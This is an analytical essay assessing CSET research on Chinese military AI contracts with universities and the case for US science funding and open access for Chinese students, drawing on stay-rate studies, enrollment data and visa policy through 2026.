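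The case for screening by university is strongest for the Seven Sons, where contracts, graduates' jobs and government oversight all support it. It is weaker for other universities. A rule against partners that ASPI rated "high" or above would have missed 22 of the 51 university suppliers. McFaul and colleagues do not report how many universities with those ratings won no contracts, so it is unknown how many the rule would exclude needlessly. A rule based on contracts would exclude Tsinghua, one of the leading workplaces for top AI researchers, because of seven contract awards.

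The findings offer little help with screening by field. The dataset is limited to AI-related contracts, so it can't show whether AI carries more risk than, say, materials science. Within AI, the contracts cover topics such as navigation and coordination among several machines, which are also standard in civilian robotics.

The contracts offer even less support for screening people by where they studied, which has direct consequences for Chinese students after the US government's 2025 decision on their visas. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA* treats academic ties to China's defense sector as a problem in themselves, objects that American universities admit thousands of Chinese nationals with such ties each year, and calls for stricter visa screening. The Washington Examiner's *This university wants to use AI to boost China's military* applies similar reasoning to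 Tsinghua graduates at OpenAI and includes a warning that it "would be foolish not to pay close attention to these hires". A fair assessment of a person would need evidence about that person, such as their past employers, funding and laboratory, which the contract data does not include.

The evidence best supports checking the particular project and laboratory involved, and treating a university's military contracts as a reason to look more closely. A study from ISDP (2026) similarly traces American institutions' work with laboratories that China officially designates for defense. But ISDP concedes that separating these from other laboratories may be "a semantic exercise", because many others also do classified or military research. Checking laboratories is more precise than checking universities, but it still requires judgment and takes far more work than consulting a list.

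### Reception

The study drew wide press coverage, partly because CSET released it on September 3, 2025, the day of a large military parade in Beijing. Chin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers had published a study on using AI to coordinate weapons at sea six days before the PLA announced a contract with the university to build such a system. Matching a publication to a contract reveals more about the university's research than counting its contracts does. Chin's total for the university is 14 contracts, one fewer than the study's. Chin also wrote that the data indicate the PLA has drawn on universities and private companies more systematically than the US military has. CSET's dataset contains no American contracts, so it can't support that comparison.

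CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, a notice about Chin's article, quotes McFaul and Bresnick. McFaul said the range of technologies showed America's "limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". Bresnick was wary of broad restrictions, saying, "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy."

Other coverage overstated the findings. Daily Excelsior's *China's deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US*, a news-agency summary of a South China Morning Post article, quotes the study as finding that China has "to some degree" succeeded in creating competition among defense suppliers, but the study's sentence begins "our findings could indicate". Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) describes the young AI companies as emerging from universities and private labs,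 although McFaul and colleagues did not trace where the companies came from. It also treats the lack of US sanctions on most suppliers as evidence that China is working to "trick consumers around the world", but Washington decides whom to sanction, and the study contains no evidence about consumers.

Detailed criticism of the study's method is hard to find. CSET has continued to use the same kind of source. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. These requests describe what the military wants to buy rather than who won the contracts.

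## The case for US science funding and open doors to foreign students

Six months before CSET released the study of military contracts, McFaul began arguing publicly for protecting federal research money and the flow of foreign students. McFaul made the case for funding in a March 2025 op-ed in The Hill, *Washington’s science cuts are a gift to Beijing*. That May, McFaul spoke to NPR about student visas for a story that WUFT, a Florida station, also ran on its site as *Rubio's move to revoke Chinese students' visas sparks condemnation*. McFaul also posted on X in April and May, including about an essay on science by Xi Jinping.

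### What China has copied

McFaul begins his argument with Beijing's imitation of American institutions. China set up its National Natural Science Foundation in 1986, inspired by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In 2010, the Chinese foundation added a biomedical division modeled on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2014, it began to pay "indirect costs", the part of a grant that covers expenses such as laboratory upkeep, shared facilities and utility bills. Beijing also approved the STAR market, a NASDAQ-style stock exchange for technology companies.

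The appeal of American universities and companies to foreign researchers is harder to copy. McFaul says this is why Beijing sponsors talent programs like the Thousand Talents Plan. McFaul concludes that the American system is still a "core strength" and that Washington should not give it up.

The op-ed lists cuts made or planned in early 2025. The NSF had dismissed 10 percent of its staff and planned to lay off up to half. The NIH and the Food and Drug Administration had dismissed nearly 2,000 people, and the NIH wanted to cap indirect costs at 15 percent. Leading universities were already cutting back graduate admissions. These cuts also affect talent directly, because federal grants fund some 83,000 science and engineering graduate students, including over a quarter of doctoral students in those fields. ITIF (2026) argues that more grants would also create more research posts for people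 who have finished their degrees, and so keep more foreign graduates in the country.

China's imitation shows what its officials admired at the time, but the three grant reforms are all more than ten years old. McFaul also urges Washington to take "a page from China's playbook" by steering more investment to priority technologies. If copying a country's policies proves that country's strength, this advice counts in China's favor. The op-ed doesn't report how many scientists the Thousand Talents Plan recruited or how good they were, so the program's existence is weak evidence that China struggles to attract people.

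Xi's own words are better evidence. According to Bishop (2025), in *Xi Jinping is investing in China's science and technology research*, the essay that the party journal Qiushi published in April 2025 was a speech from June 2024. SCSP's *The Missing Piece in China's Innovation Power* (2024), from a Washington think tank, quotes Xi as saying that China's capacity for original innovation was "still relatively weak" and that it had a "shortage of top scientific talent". Xi had a reason to stress the shortfall, since the speech called for greater effort, but Chinese leaders seldom volunteer such weaknesses. Bishop, like McFaul, contrasted China's investment with the American cuts.

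Spending figures support McFaul's claim that the American lead is shrinking. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, puts China's projected 2026 science budget at $172 billion, against an estimated $193 billion for the US government. The gap is wider among universities. According to CSIS's *Competing with China's Public R&D Model*, Chinese universities spent about 74 percent as much on research as American ones in 2023.

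### The recommendations

McFaul mostly recommends a general direction for policy and leaves the specific measures to others. The first two recommendations in the table come from the 2023 post on STEM graduates, and the rest come from the op-ed.

| Year | Recommendation | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Make STEM programs more accessible | Names community colleges and four-year institutions, but no program or budget |
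| 2023 | Let people with advanced STEM degrees keep immigrating | Points to the H-1B work visa reforms in President Biden's order on AI, but gives no numbers |
| 2025 | Sustain federal research funding | Names the agencies and cuts at issue, but no target |
| 2025 | Avoid directives that limit talent inflows | Names no visa rule and doesn't say what security screening is acceptable |
| 2025 | Steer more investment to priority technologies | Names no technologies, agency or mechanism |

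The op-ed also identifies two problems without proposing a remedy: universities are slow to pass technology to industry, and Congress's annual budgets are poorly suited to long projects.

The last recommendation is in some tension with the defense of existing agencies. Federal money supports high-risk research partly because scientists can propose their own projects, and they have less freedom to do so when the government picks priorities. ITIF goes much further in testimony to Congress and calls on the United States to abandon "investigator-led basic research" as its dominant model. If ITIF is right, restoring the old budgets would preserve a system that no longer suits the competition with China. McFaul wants both more government direction and sustained support for basic research, but doesn't say how to divide the money between them.

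### The 90 percent stay rate

NPR reports that around 90 percent of Chinese nationals who came to study STEM subjects between 2000 and 2015 stayed and worked in the United States. McFaul calls this "a really important force multiplier".

The number comes from *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), a CSET study that McFaul did not work on. More than 55,000 Chinese nationals completed STEM doctorates at US universities between 2000 and 2015, and about 50,000 of them were still living in the US in February 2017. NPR applied this finding about doctoral graduates to all students and treated living in the country as working there. Axios had warned in 2022 that the analysis left out bachelor's and master's graduates.

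Those graduates are much more likely to leave. O'Brien, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, estimated how many international graduates of 2012 to 2020 still lived in the United States in 2021. The share was 17 percent for bachelor's degrees, half for master's degrees and three quarters for doctorates, or 41 percent overall. These figures cover all nationalities and fields. They may be somewhat low, because O'Brien divided the number of graduates living in the country by the number of degrees awarded, so a student who earned both a bachelor's and a master's degree there counts as two degrees but only one resident. But double counting could hardly explain the gap between 17 percent and 90 percent.

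Undergraduates made up 29 percent of Chinese students in the United States in 2025/26, based on figures in Childs (2026), a release on *Open Doors*, the Institute of International Education's annual count. Many others were taking master's degrees. The 90 percent figure is a poor predictor of what either group will do.

For doctoral graduates, the finding holds up well. Recent graduates, who have had little time to leave, did not inflate it, since 96 percent of the Chinese graduates of 2000 and 2001 were still in the country in 2017. Newer official data show a decline of only two or three points among graduates at a similar stage. NCSES's *Residence of 2017–19 U.S. S&E doctorate recipients on temporary visas* shows that 83 percent of 15,800 Chinese graduates from those years lived in the United States in 2023. In the CSET study, the rate was 85 or 86 percent for Chinese nationals who had graduated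 between 2010 and 2013, roughly three to seven years before the survey. NCSES's inclusion of the social sciences could account for some of the decline.

Publication records suggest that foreign graduates may leave the United States at a much higher rate than CSET's survey implies. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linked dissertations to later publications to see where US-trained scientists worked. About 25 percent had left the country within 15 years, and for AI the share was between 20 and 30 percent. These percentages include American graduates, who seldom emigrate, and foreigners earn a little under half of the doctorates. As many as half of the foreign graduates who remain active in research may therefore have left by then. The sample includes only people with at least five publications, so it overrepresents academics, who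 may move abroad more readily than engineers in industry. Shvadron and colleagues don't give a separate rate for Chinese nationals.

They also found that the United States keeps much of the benefit when scientists leave. American patent holders account for about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to emigrants' earlier research and 50 percent of citations to the work they publish after leaving. The destination country's share rises from about 2 percent to 10 percent. This supports McFaul's case for training foreign scientists even if the stay rate is lower than NPR's story suggests. However, patent citations don't capture secret military uses, which worry critics most.

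### Retention and new arrivals in AI

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It uses an earlier sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

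Because there are only 100 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent, if they are treated as a random sample. The count also doesn't show how much each person matters. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned, founded Moonshot AI, which makes some of the best open models in the world.

A larger limit is that the sample was fixed in 2019. A student who finished a degree in Beijing in 2021 and decided against an American doctorate could not appear in it. If Chinese researchers had stopped coming to America in 2020, Sheehan and Zhuang would still have found 87 out of 100. McFaul's warning about talent inflows concerns new arrivals, which their retention figure doesn't measure.

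The evidence on arrivals is worse for the United States. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of authors who came from China rose from 29 percent to nearly half. The share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. The trend continued in the later Carnegie China count, which found more of the world's leading AI researchers in China than in the United States by 2025. The American share can fall even while retention stays high if most new researchers start their careers in China and stay there.

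Science as a whole shows a similar pattern. A study cited by CSIS counted 36,599 leading researchers in the United States in 2020 and 31,781 in 2024, while China's number rose from 18,805 to 32,511. The American loss was about a third of the Chinese gain. Most of that gain probably came from scientists who were already in China, so the United States would not have prevented it by keeping all of its researchers.

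### Espionage and technology transfer

The Trump administration sees students from China as a security risk. Its officials told NPR that these students take American know-how home and can help steal intellectual property while they are in the US. FDD makes the related economic argument that China can often use espionage and foreign research to match American capabilities without paying the full cost of developing them. If that is right, a larger American research budget would partly subsidize Chinese research.

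High stay rates don't rule out the risk of espionage, because someone can pass on research while living in California, and a few well-placed people could do more harm than thousands of ordinary graduates. Corrigan, whose study found the high stay rate, told Axios that research security was still a concern. Neither McFaul's op-ed nor the remarks NPR printed mention espionage. Only the later study of military contracts addresses security, and it calls for detailed risk assessments.

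Others have replied more fully. Nicholas Burns, a former US ambassador to China, told NPR that people with ties to Chinese military or intelligence services should stay out, but that it was "not rational" to revoke visas from such a broad category of students. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* proposes open access to education and basic research, with tighter controls in defined areas such as advanced chipmaking and military AI. It recommends screening projects rather than nationalities and giving universities federal money to help them do it.

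The Quincy Institute supports this with the record of the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review counted at least 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. About a third of the cases had led to convictions by 2021. After 2018, departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 percent, and two thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better opportunities in China probably also contributed. Court cases also cover only the espionage that investigators detect. Still, the record suggests that broad suspicion drives some scientists out of the United States and that Chinese laboratories benefit.

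### Researchers trained in China

More than half of the staff at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, trained entirely in China, according to the Hoover Institution, which cites its scholar Amy Zegart. This suggests that a country with as many graduates as China may not need to attract foreign students, which poses a different problem for McFaul's argument. He told NPR that attracting them is "America's No. 1 advantage" and something China can't do.

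The finding weakens the claim that China depends on talent from abroad, but it doesn't make foreign students less valuable to America, which has far fewer graduates of its own. It also weakens one reason for excluding Chinese students, because keeping them out will slow China less if Chinese universities can train people to build leading AI models. American laboratories would still lose the work those students could have done.

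"More than half" is also consistent with many employees having experience abroad. According to the Hoover Institution, returnees led more than 70 percent of university and national projects in China in 2023. Foreign training may therefore matter more for those who direct Chinese research than for the average team member. This supports McFaul's opponents as much as McFaul, because a small number of returnees could transfer a great deal.

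### Visas and funding by late 2026

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* (2025) reported that future applicants from China and Hong Kong would also face closer scrutiny. The State Department had just paused new interviews for student visas worldwide. The pause was temporary and did not affect interviews already scheduled, according to TIME.

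President Trump soon took a different position. In June he included access for Chinese students in a trade deal with Beijing, and the State Department did not answer when the Los Angeles Times (2025) asked whether Rubio's policy still applied. The Associated Press (2025) reported that in August Trump said 600,000 Chinese students could come. That is more than twice the number then in the country. The White House then said he was continuing existing policy and proposing no increase, according to The Blaze's *White House clarifies position on Chinese students after MAGA backlash*.

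It is unclear how many Chinese students lost their visas. CNA's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026) gives the State Department's total for Trump's second term, but that total includes other nationalities and types of visa.

Later restrictions applied to students from every country. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule requiring students who need more than four years to request an extension, and barring graduate students from changing universities (Milliken, 2026, *Policy primer*). The extension requirement would have affected many doctoral students, whose degrees often take more than four years. A federal court temporarily blocked the rule on September 14, the day before it was due to take effect. By mid-November a final judgment had replaced the temporary order, though the government could still appeal, according to NAFSA (2026),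 an association of international educators.

In October the department proposed charging universities $70,000 for each foreign graduate who applies for Optional Practical Training, which lets graduates work in their field on a student visa, and $30,000 for an extension. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported the plan in *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the Chinese students in official counts are on this program. It is the usual first step from a degree to a work visa, so the fee could discourage applicants and reduce the share of graduates who stay.

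Chinese enrollment fell by 4 percent in 2025/26, to 254,458. It had peaked at about 373,000 in 2019/20 and has fallen every year since, so about nine tenths of the total decline came before 2025/26, the first academic year after Rubio's announcement. The pandemic, earlier visa restrictions and stronger Chinese universities are more likely than the announcement to have caused most of the decline. The number of international doctoral students rose by 3 percent in 2025/26, while the number of master's students fell by 22 percent. But the doctoral total changes slowly because it includes people who enrolled years earlier.

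The losses continued the following autumn, when a survey of 809 institutions found 9 percent fewer international students overall and 15 percent fewer new ones, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). The universities blamed visa and travel restrictions, rising costs and competition from other countries. Fanta Aw, who heads NAFSA, said that worries about research funding also put students off and that some were choosing China. China has introduced a "K visa" to make it easier for foreigners to start companies or join research there. McFaul's remark that China is not a major draw for foreign students may need revising if many of them go there.

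A federal judge blocked the NIH's cap on indirect costs in 2025, but ITIF was still arguing against cuts to the science agencies in April 2026. According to ifeng, the administration began dismantling the federal grant process in 2025 and seeking more political influence over which projects receive money.

None of these measures can be traced to McFaul's work, and most go against its recommendations. Trump spoke more softly about Chinese students during trade talks with Beijing, and those talks are enough to explain the change. The 2023 advice on immigration matched government policy, but Biden had signed the order on AI before CSET published the post.
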